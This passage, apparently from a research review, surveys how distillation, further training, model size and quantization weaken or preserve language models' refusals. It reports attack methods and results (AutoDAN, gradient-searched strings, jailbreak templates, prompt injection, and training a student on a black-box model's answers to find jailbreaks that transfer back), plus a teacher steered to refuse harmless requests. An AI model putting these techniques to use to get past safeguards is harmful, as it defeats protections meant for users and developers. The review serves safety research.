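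Chat models normally receive text with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The researchers used this chat format in some training runs and plain text without markers in others, but in the main tests they gave every student its requests in the chat format. They also trained copies of the students on the same text with no teacher. The table shows attack success rates in percent. (For Gemma without a teacher in plain format, the paper's appendix also gives a SORRY-Bench figure of 17.8.)

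| Student | Test | Before | Teacher, plain format | Teacher, chat format | No teacher, plain format | No teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 12.2 | 22.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 28.7 | 53.2 |
| | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 35.2 | 41.7 |
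| | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 17.8 | 31.9 |

Distillation in the chat format made every student less safe on HarmBench and two other benchmarks. In the plain format the changes were mostly small, except that Llama's HarmBench rate rose by 17.63 points. That increase may be specific to the distillation loss used, because with two other losses the plain-format Llama student scored 12.5% and 12.6%, almost the same as before training.

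Training on harmless instructions was enough to weaken refusal, and copying a teacher added little. In the chat format, attack success for Gemma and Qwen rose by an average of 15.3 points with a teacher and 14.6 points without one. Llama did worse with a teacher, but under the other two losses its HarmBench attack success rate was about 26%, much closer to the 22.5% without one.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that safety training links refusal to the chat markers, and that training on thousands of helpful answers that follow those markers weakens the link. Consistent with this explanation, the refusal direction's cosine similarity to the original was between 0.53 and 0.75 after chat-format distillation, but at least 0.97 after plain-format distillation.

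But the plain format partly shifts the damage to plain-format requests, which the main tests didn't cover. On those requests, the plain-format students' SORRY-Bench rates were 13 to 21 points higher than those of the original models tested the same way. Anyone who runs an open model can choose the format, so an attacker would simply leave out the markers.

When the student received the chat format and the teacher received plain text, SORRY-Bench rates rose by only about 2 points in Llama and Gemma. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters most. But training on the same answers in the same format without a teacher had raised Gemma's rate by 37 points. The teacher therefore seems to have protected the student despite receiving a mismatched format, which is hard to explain.

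### Distilling refusals

Even training on a teacher's refusals, rather than on harmless text, can make a student less likely to refuse unsafe requests. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They gave 28,190 unsafe prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three chat models on its replies. They then tested the students on the 3,150 prompts of MultiJail, also in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. The teacher gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of these prompts.

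| Student | Unsafe before | Unsafe after training on all replies | Unsafe after training on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's rise after training on all the replies is not significant over repeated runs, but the other two rises are. Part of Qwen's rise comes from a gain in fluency. Most of its Swahili replies were invalid before distillation. Afterwards, the invalid share fell by about 10% and the unsafe share rose by about the same amount.

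Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose three causes. First, the student may learn from the teacher's careful partial answers to engage with unsafe requests without learning where to stop. A judge model put a third of the teacher's replies in this "boundary" group, which includes steering an unsafe role-play somewhere harmless instead of flatly refusing. Second, the student may magnify the teacher's own weaknesses. Third, training on a narrow task may overwrite what the student knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

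The last column of the table supports the first explanation. Without the boundary replies, two of the students became safer than they were originally, and Gemma's loss of safety shrank by more than half. There was some forgetting, as accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell by 5 to 8 points. But accuracy fell about as much in the students trained only on simple refusals, so forgetting can't explain why those students were safer. No experiment tested whether the teacher's weaknesses grew in the student. The results also don't show whether the students trained only on simple refusals began to refuse harmless requests, which would make part of their improvement worthless.

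### What the student takes from its teacher

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), König, Kazmi and colleagues isolated the teacher's influence. They weakened a 7-billion-parameter chat model's refusals by subtracting the refusal direction from its activations. They then had the weakened model answer 1,000 harmless prompts and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. A control student learned from the unaltered model's answers to the same prompts. The students had the same size, starting point and prompts, so any difference between them had to come from the teacher.

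At the strongest setting, the weakened Qwen2.5-7B teacher complied with 92 of 100 harmful requests, up from 4. Its student complied with 60 and the control student with 6, so the student inherited (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 61%, of the teacher's loss of safety. Llama-2-7B's students hardly changed until their teacher complied with almost every harmful request, and then they inherited 25% to 32% of its loss. The training prompts contained nothing harmful, so a developer who screened them for harmful requests would not have detected the problem.

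The researchers didn't try subtracting a random direction, so some of the effect could come from general damage to the teacher. They also expect the effect to be weaker when teacher and student come from different base models. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In one setting, unsafe behaviour was 20 points more common than in a control group trained on data of the same format, although the effect varied a lot between training runs.

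Further training barely weakened the control students' safety, with compliance rising from 1% to 2% in Llama and from 4% to 6% in Qwen. This may be entirely because they trained on far less text than Budathoki and colleagues' students did. But they also learned from answers that the same model had written, so there was little in the training to change them. If that is what protected them, the harm comes less from further training itself than from training on answers from another source.

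### Students that become safer

A teacher can also pass on safety that lasts. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, started from SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had rewritten unsafe web pages as safe text and refusals before its main training. SafeLM's safety survives later training unusually well, but the model is weak at most other things. They tried to transfer the safety without the weakness. The student writes its own replies and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities at every token.

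The table shows the results for a student of the same size. All the models also received ordinary safety training. The researchers tested them on plain harmful requests before and after one pass of training on school maths problems.

| Model | Attack success before maths | Attack success after maths | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, ordinary safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
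| Student, corrected by an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
| Student, trained on SafeLM's replies | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Student, corrected by SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| SafeLM itself | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |

All four student models appeared safe at first, and differences in their safety emerged only after the maths training. Those differences depended on both the teacher and the distillation method. Shang and colleagues argue that a student trained to copy finished replies never learns to recover from its own bad openings, because the teacher doesn't produce such openings.

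The method also worked on larger students from another model family, though less well. After the maths training, attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 11.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the version given ordinary safety training. The same-size student lost its advantage when at least a fifth of the later training examples were harmful.

A student doesn't have to copy everything its teacher does. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers steered a teacher until it refused nearly all harmless requests, but its students learned safety from it without becoming overcautious.

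Earlier work on image classifiers gave evidence that robustness can pass to a smaller network. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, found that a student could inherit much of a robust teacher's resistance to attack even when it trained only on clean images. Their own method trains the student to give the same answer on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one. This teaches the student to keep its answer stable, whereas defensive distillation only hid the gradient. Students trained this way were more robust than adversarially trained networks of the same architecture, so the teacher improved robustness without adding parameters.

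However, Shao, Yi and colleagues (2022) found in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* that standard distillation failed to preserve robustness. The student models kept it when they were also trained to match the teacher's gradients with respect to the input pixels.

### Jailbreaks that carry back to the teacher

Distillation can also create a risk for the teacher. An attacker who can reach a model only through a website can train a student on its answers, search for jailbreaks on the student, and try them on the teacher. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on three pairs of open models from different families. They trained each student on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and never sent the teacher a harmful request. They also mixed in the student's own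 refusals so that it would still refuse harmful requests.

As training went on, jailbreaks that worked well on the student succeeded more often on the teacher. This was true of both a fixed collection of 10,329 jailbreak prompts and strings found by gradient search on the student.

Their explanation is that the two models come to represent text in similar ways, so a prompt that exploits a flaw in one model's representation also exploits it in the other's. To measure similarity, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and, for each one, listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model. The score is the number of neighbours that both models list, divided by the number that either lists. In one pair, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to sharing about 59.

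Across 20 open models, attacks never transferred weakly between pairs with very similar representations, though they also transferred strongly between some dissimilar pairs. Stevinson and colleagues found a similar pattern in toy networks, where attacks transferred best between networks that arranged their features alike. The distillation experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that similar representations cause transfer, because a student also picks up its teacher's style and way of answering. Similarity levelled off early in training, and the rise in transfer did not follow it closely. Training a student on a third model's answers would have been a useful control.

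All of this can happen even when the student is nearly as large as the teacher. In one pair, the teacher had 8 billion parameters and the student had 7 billion. Distilling within the Llama family barely changed similarity.

### Reasoning models distilled without shrinking

In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released six models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples to pass on the reasoning skills of its 671-billion-parameter model R1. One of the six started as Llama 3.3 70B, a safety-trained chat model, which DeepSeek trained further without compressing it.

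Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested both versions in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*. The last row covers prompt injection, which means slipping in instructions that override the ones a model is supposed to follow.

| Measure | Llama 3.3 70B | After distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% |
| Safe replies, help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% |
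| Safe replies, misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% |
| Safe replies, phishing | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Success of jailbreaks | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Success of prompt injection | 25.1% | 39.0% |

Zhou and colleagues write that distillation consistently lowered safety, but jailbreaks worked less often on the distilled model. The distilled model sometimes identified the danger in its reasoning before it answered. This helps little where users can read the reasoning, because on the jailbreak prompts only 15.3% of the reasoning was safe, compared with 28.7% of the final answers.

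The same pair gave mixed results in Chinese. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, found that the distilled 70-billion-parameter model recognized risky content less accurately (82.6%, down from 87.4%). But it refused slightly more risky questions, and its rate of harmful replies fell from 6.9% to 3.5%. They also compared the five smaller models with instruction-trained versions of Qwen and Llama, and three of the five did worse at recognizing risks. Those comparisons are misleading because DeepSeek built the five on base models without that instruction training, so they may never have had the safety they appear to have lost.

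Developers can restore at least some safety without adding parameters. Zhang, Lei and colleagues trained R1 and all six students on about 50,000 more examples, a mix of safety instructions and reasoning problems. Refusals of risky questions rose by 18%, with no significant loss of reasoning. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), training on another model's safety data improved an R1-distilled model's safety by 25.3%, but its reasoning got worse.

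### Compression or further training

Further training accounts for nearly all the harm measured in these studies. The 70-billion-parameter Llama kept all its parameters but became less safe on several tests. In Shang and colleagues' study, attack success against Llama-3-8B with ordinary safety training and no distillation rose from 0.5% to 16.7% after one training pass through maths problems. In Budathoki and colleagues' experiments, training on harmless instructions weakened safety about as much without a teacher model as with one.

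Larger models did not reliably lose less safety, and model family seems to matter more than size. When Budathoki and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma on the same chat-format text without a teacher, its SORRY-Bench rate rose by 34 points, compared with 37 for the 2-billion version. On HarmBench, the larger Gemma lost more safety. Zhang, Liu and colleagues repeated their refusal training on models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, and unsafe replies rose by 8.4 points in Llama-2-13B, 6.8 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.9 in Qwen3-14B.

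These studies don't fully rule out compression as a cause of weaker safety. They mostly compare a student model before and after distillation, so any weakness caused by its small size is already present in the baseline. But they do show that a distilled model's additional failures are poor evidence that it lacks the capacity for safe behavior.

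## Whether small language models are easier to jailbreak than large ones

If crowded features or scarce parameters make a network easy to attack, a chat model designed to be small should be easier to jailbreak than a large one. (The law of robustness probably doesn't apply to language models, so it adds little here.) Surveys of released models give conflicting results on whether size matters. In experiments that hold more of the training constant, size can matter, but the effect depends on the attack and on the safety training.

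### Surveys of released models

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 chat models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They asked each model 70 harmful questions, both directly and through 11 jailbreak methods. The rank correlation between model size and average attack success rate was +0.11, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.51). Two methods tended to work better on larger models. The correlation was +0.44 for AutoDAN, which evolves new prompts from human-written jailbreaks, and +0.50 for SimpleAdaptive, which adds an optimized string to an elaborate template.

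The smallest models often seem too weak to follow complicated attacks. AutoDAN succeeded 34.3% of the time against SmolLM2-360M and 61.4% of the time against the 1.7-billion-parameter version. Gemma-3-270M, one of the smallest of the 59 models, had the lowest average attack success rate, 20.1%. When Wang and colleagues scored how relevant the replies were to the harmful question, the model families that best resisted complicated attacks gave the least relevant replies.

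*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) compared seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 250 prompts each. Larger models tended to be safer, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The lack of significance is weak evidence against an effect of size, because with only seven models a correlation must reach about 0.79 in magnitude to be significant.

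Nobody has validated the judge model against human labels, and it counted heavily caveated partial answers as harmful. Llama-3.1-8B ranked as the most vulnerable of the seven models under a judge that looked for refusal phrases, but as the second safest under the judge model. The choice of judge hardly changes the correlation with size, which is −0.63 when calculated from the phrase-matching results.

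In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) tested 12 models across a much wider range of sizes, from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates. The last column of the table gives the share of replies to the templated requests that were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance.

| Model | Success, plain requests | Success, templates | Unclear replies |
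|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 4.8% | 25.4% | 9.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B (47B) | 6.0% | 41.0% | 5.8% |

Success fell steeply with model size in both the Qwen and Llama families, but the templates weren't much more effective against small models than large ones. The small models were already worse at refusing plain requests, and the templates multiplied the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by a roughly similar factor for every model. That factor was about 8 for Qwen2.5-72B and between 6 and 18 across all 12 models. It was slightly higher on average for small models, but Pal found that a small rate of judge error could account for most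 of that difference.

Pal's comparison also mixes size with compression. The models below 8 billion parameters ran locally at 4 bits, while the larger ones ran on online services with different sampling settings. The judge may also have counted some unclear replies as successes. Even if every unclear reply was wrongly counted, attack success would average about 40% for the small models other than Phi and 16% for the large ones, so judge error alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

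The surveys may disagree partly because they cover different model sizes. In the Qwen2.5 family, the steepest fall in Pal's results comes between 7 and 72 billion parameters, far above Wang and colleagues' range. Within that range, average success against Qwen2.5 rose only from 40.5% at 0.5 billion parameters to 43.2% at 3 billion. The choice of templates and judge also matters. Human-written templates worked 70.8% of the time on Qwen2.5-0.5B in Pal's tests but only 14.9% of the time in Wang and colleagues' tests.

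Vulnerability doesn't always change steadily with size. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks worked better on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the 9-billion Qwen3.5 and the 12-billion Gemma than on smaller or larger models in the same families.

### Models of the same size with different training

Wang and colleagues tested seven versions of TinyLlama, all with 1.1 billion parameters, and average attack success ranged from 25.7% to 58.8%. When a survey compares models from different developers, differences this large between models of the same size can easily hide an effect of size or be mistaken for one.

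Some of the differences come from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The average attack success rate against MiniCPM-2B rose from 41.7% after training on example answers to 60.5% after preference training. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, found a similar pattern in Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Ten attempts with jailbreak templates broke it on 50% of requests after training on example answers, 67% after preference training, and 90% after a last stage that rewarded automatically checkable answers.

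The amount of training data is another confounder. In Wang and colleagues' survey, models trained on more text were better at refusing plain harmful requests (the correlation between amount of training text and attack success was −0.49), but they were no better at resisting Crescendo, an attack that leads the model toward a harmful request over several turns.

Safety training can make a model harder to jailbreak, while better language ability can make it easier. Plain harmful requests succeeded 75.7% of the time against the 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM 2 chat model and 18.6% against the 12-billion version. But AutoDAN attacks succeeded 65.7% of the time against the smaller model and 85.7% against the larger one, possibly because the larger model was better at following an elaborately disguised request. A near-zero correlation between model size and attack success could therefore come from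 two effects of size that cancel out.

### Attacks with and without adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, removed some of these confounders by training models of many sizes on the same six simple tasks, including recognizing spam, judging film reviews and choosing the more harmless of two replies. They mainly used Pythia, a family of ten language models trained on the same text, and turned them into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The attacks added a short string to each input. Howe and colleagues counted only inputs the model had classified correctly before the attack, so they didn't mistake low ability for low robustness.

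In models with no training against attacks, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, an attack that worked almost every time on the smallest Pythia model worked less than 20% of the time on the largest. On spam, attacks succeeded more often at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no clear difference. Size helped Qwen2.5 classifiers even less. If a general shortage of parameters or dimensions made small models vulnerable, they should have been weaker more consistently.

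The pattern was clearer for Qwen2.5 chat models that had already received safety training. The attack turned refusals into answers less often as model size increased. Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from the same amount of safety training.

One study tested adversarial training on language models of different sizes. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 of the altered inputs to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but used more computation overall because each round required more.

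With enough rounds, attack success fell below 5% for models of every size, so the small models had enough capacity to resist this attack on these tasks. They had more trouble with unfamiliar attacks. After training on strings at the end of the input, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness when the string was placed 90% of the way through, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted a string at the start of the input.

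Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attackers and defenders need. On the spam task, they calculated how much an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time. If the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before to keep the same success rate. The attacker had this advantage at every model size, but it shrank as models grew. If that trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more computation than defending it.

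### What an attack costs

Each query to a larger model takes more computation, so attacking it does too, even if it is no more robust. This complicates the comparison by Ehghaghi and colleagues, who attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 with three methods and counted the arithmetic operations. One method uses gradients to search for a string, another has a second model rewrite the prompt after each failure, and the third picks from eight ready-made templates. The attacker had at most ten queries per request.

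| Measure | Attack | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillions of operations to break half the requests | Gradient search | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| | Rewriting | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| | Templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |
| Success within ten queries | Gradient search | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| | Rewriting | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| | Templates | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Breaking the largest model by gradient search took 20 times as much computation as breaking the smallest. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each search step takes about 15 times as much computation. That leaves a factor of only about 1.3 for any extra steps the search needed. With templates, breaking the largest model took 2.8 times as much computation as breaking the smallest. Both totals include the computation used by a judge model to process every reply, which is about the same whatever the size of the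 target. This lowers the ratio for templates, which use less computation than gradient search.

The final success rates, which fell from 99% to 73%, are better evidence that size helped against gradient search. But the search ran for only ten steps, compared with up to 128 in Howe and colleagues' work, and a longer search might narrow the gap. Templates and rewriting, which anyone can use without access to the weights, broke the 7-billion-parameter model almost as easily as the smallest.

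Differences in training between models of the same size changed these results about as much as differences in size did. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training against prompts in ordinary language. The extra training lowered the success rate of rewriting requests from 98% to 75%, but the success rate of gradient search was higher, at 67% compared with 36% for the original model.

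Attackers can also use a small model to jailbreak a larger one. Jailbreak strings found on Qwen2.5-0.5B worked on Qwen3-8B for 15% of requests in one benchmark and 6% in another, and finding them took a fraction of the compute needed to search on the larger model.

### Three sizes with the same data and safety training

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) made the most closely matched comparison of chat models of different sizes in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started from open models trained only to predict text, all with the same data recipe (a fixed way of selecting and mixing documents). At each of three sizes, they took models from three pretraining runs and gave each model the same instruction and safety training four times, with the examples in a different order each time. This produced 12 models per size, and each model answered each of 3,212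 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

| Parameters | Average non-refusal rate | Range over 12 models | Prompts always refused | Prompts never refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 78.4% | 74.6–80.5% | 0.0% | 15.4% |
| 300 million | 70.3% | 63.5–77.5% | 0.7% | 13.4% |
| 1 billion | 49.1% | 46.2–51.9% | 11.6% | 8.5% |

The 1-billion-parameter models refused far more often than the smaller ones, and even the worst of them did better than the best 300-million-parameter model. All the models used the same safety recipe, so differences between developers' recipes can't explain this.

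The exact size of the effect is less certain, partly because the judge missed many refusals. Across 150 models with 1 billion parameters each, correction with human labels lowered the measured non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. The audits behind this correction covered only models of that size, and the judge's error rate may differ for smaller models. A non-refusal may also be useless to an attacker, especially if it comes from a model with 150 million parameters.

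Some of the smaller models were pretrained on more text than intended, so Chang and colleagues used checkpoints saved near the intended amount. They assumed that the learning rate had followed the same schedule in each run, but could only partly check this. If the smaller models were also trained on less text than the larger ones, any difference between them could come from size or from the amount of training.

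The results fit the capacity and interference arguments, but they also fit Howe and colleagues' explanation that larger models learn more from the same safety examples. Further safety training at all three sizes would help distinguish between these explanations.

Changing the safety data lowered the non-refusal rate almost as much as increasing model size did. Chang and colleagues replaced about 111,000 of the 866,000 examples in the first stage of instruction training with other public safety data, keeping the number of refusals of harmful prompts the same. At 1 billion parameters, the non-refusal rate fell 24 points, from 49% to 25%. Going from 150 million to 1 billion parameters had lowered it by 29 points. Models of this size can therefore learn to refuse harmful prompts much more often than they did after training on the original data, which supports the weak-training argument.

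### What a single model can show

Chang and colleagues mainly tested whether two models with the same data and safety training fail on the same jailbreaks. They trained 150 models with 1 billion parameters each, using 25 data recipes, three pretraining runs per recipe and two rounds of safety training per run. For every prompt, they measured how often each model failed to refuse, then correlated these rates between models, correcting for the noise from sampling only 20 replies per prompt.

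Two models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984. Two models from different runs on the same data had a correlation of 0.811, only slightly above the 0.779 for models trained on different data. Even repeating a run with the same random seed on different hardware gave only about 0.84, because tiny differences in the calculations build up during training. Which jailbreaks work therefore depends heavily on random differences between training runs.

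This fits the toy experiments of Stevinson and colleagues, where separately trained networks could arrange the same features differently and so have different weak points. Chang and colleagues didn't measure overlap between features, so their result doesn't show that interference is the cause.

A study that tests one small model and one large model can't separate the effect of size from chance differences between pretraining runs. Among 91 jailbreak templates, the most effective one was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed about a quarter of the time on a model from another run. Showing that small models are especially weak against a particular attack therefore requires testing models from several pretraining runs at each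 size.

Overall failure rates are more stable. The standard error was 3.4 points with one model per data recipe and 2.0 with three pretraining runs. This is small compared with the 29-point difference between the smallest and largest models, but larger than many of the differences reported between models of similar size.

Studies of quantization and pruning largely avoid this problem, because the compressed model comes from the same pretraining run as the original. But a weakness that appears in one compressed model might not appear if someone pretrained the model again and compressed it the same way. Researchers also don't know how much models with many billions of parameters vary between pretraining runs.

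### A quantized larger model or a small one at the same memory

About a gigabyte of memory can hold a larger model at 4 bits or a smaller one at full precision. Lin and colleagues favoured the larger, quantized model in their benchmark of small models. The table breaks down the composite scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B, quantized with GPTQ, and four models with about half a billion parameters or fewer.

| Model | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness |
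|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4 bits | 78.6% | 40.4% | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 65.7% | 27.6% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 51.5% | 48.6% | 60.2% | 47.5% |
| H2O-Danube3-500M | 61.9% | 29.0% | 56.9% | 43.3% |
| MobiLlama-500M | 55.8% | 32.3% | 48.0% | 45.7% |

The quantized model's lead over Qwen2.5-0.5B is smallest in robustness, at 5 points. This score measures how well a model handles noisy text and inputs unlike its training data. It includes no jailbreaks, and Lin and colleagues left out the test suite's safety category. Their results support choosing the quantized model for a product that must handle typing errors and unfamiliar questions, but they aren't evidence that it refuses harmful requests more reliably.

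The advantage of starting with a larger model also depends on the compression method. Pruning half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights in the 2:4 pattern with Wanda lowered its robustness score from 71.6% to 47.3%. The unpruned Llama-3.2-3B scored 66.4%, although it has fewer parameters than the pruned model retains.

Wang and colleagues attacked both of the Qwen2.5 models that fit in a gigabyte, though only before quantization, and succeeded about 40% of the time against each. The larger model had no clear advantage against jailbreaks, and quantizing it is unlikely to create one. Since 4-bit methods differ so much in how they affect refusals, an engineer would have to test the quantized version with attacks designed for it before choosing it for its security.
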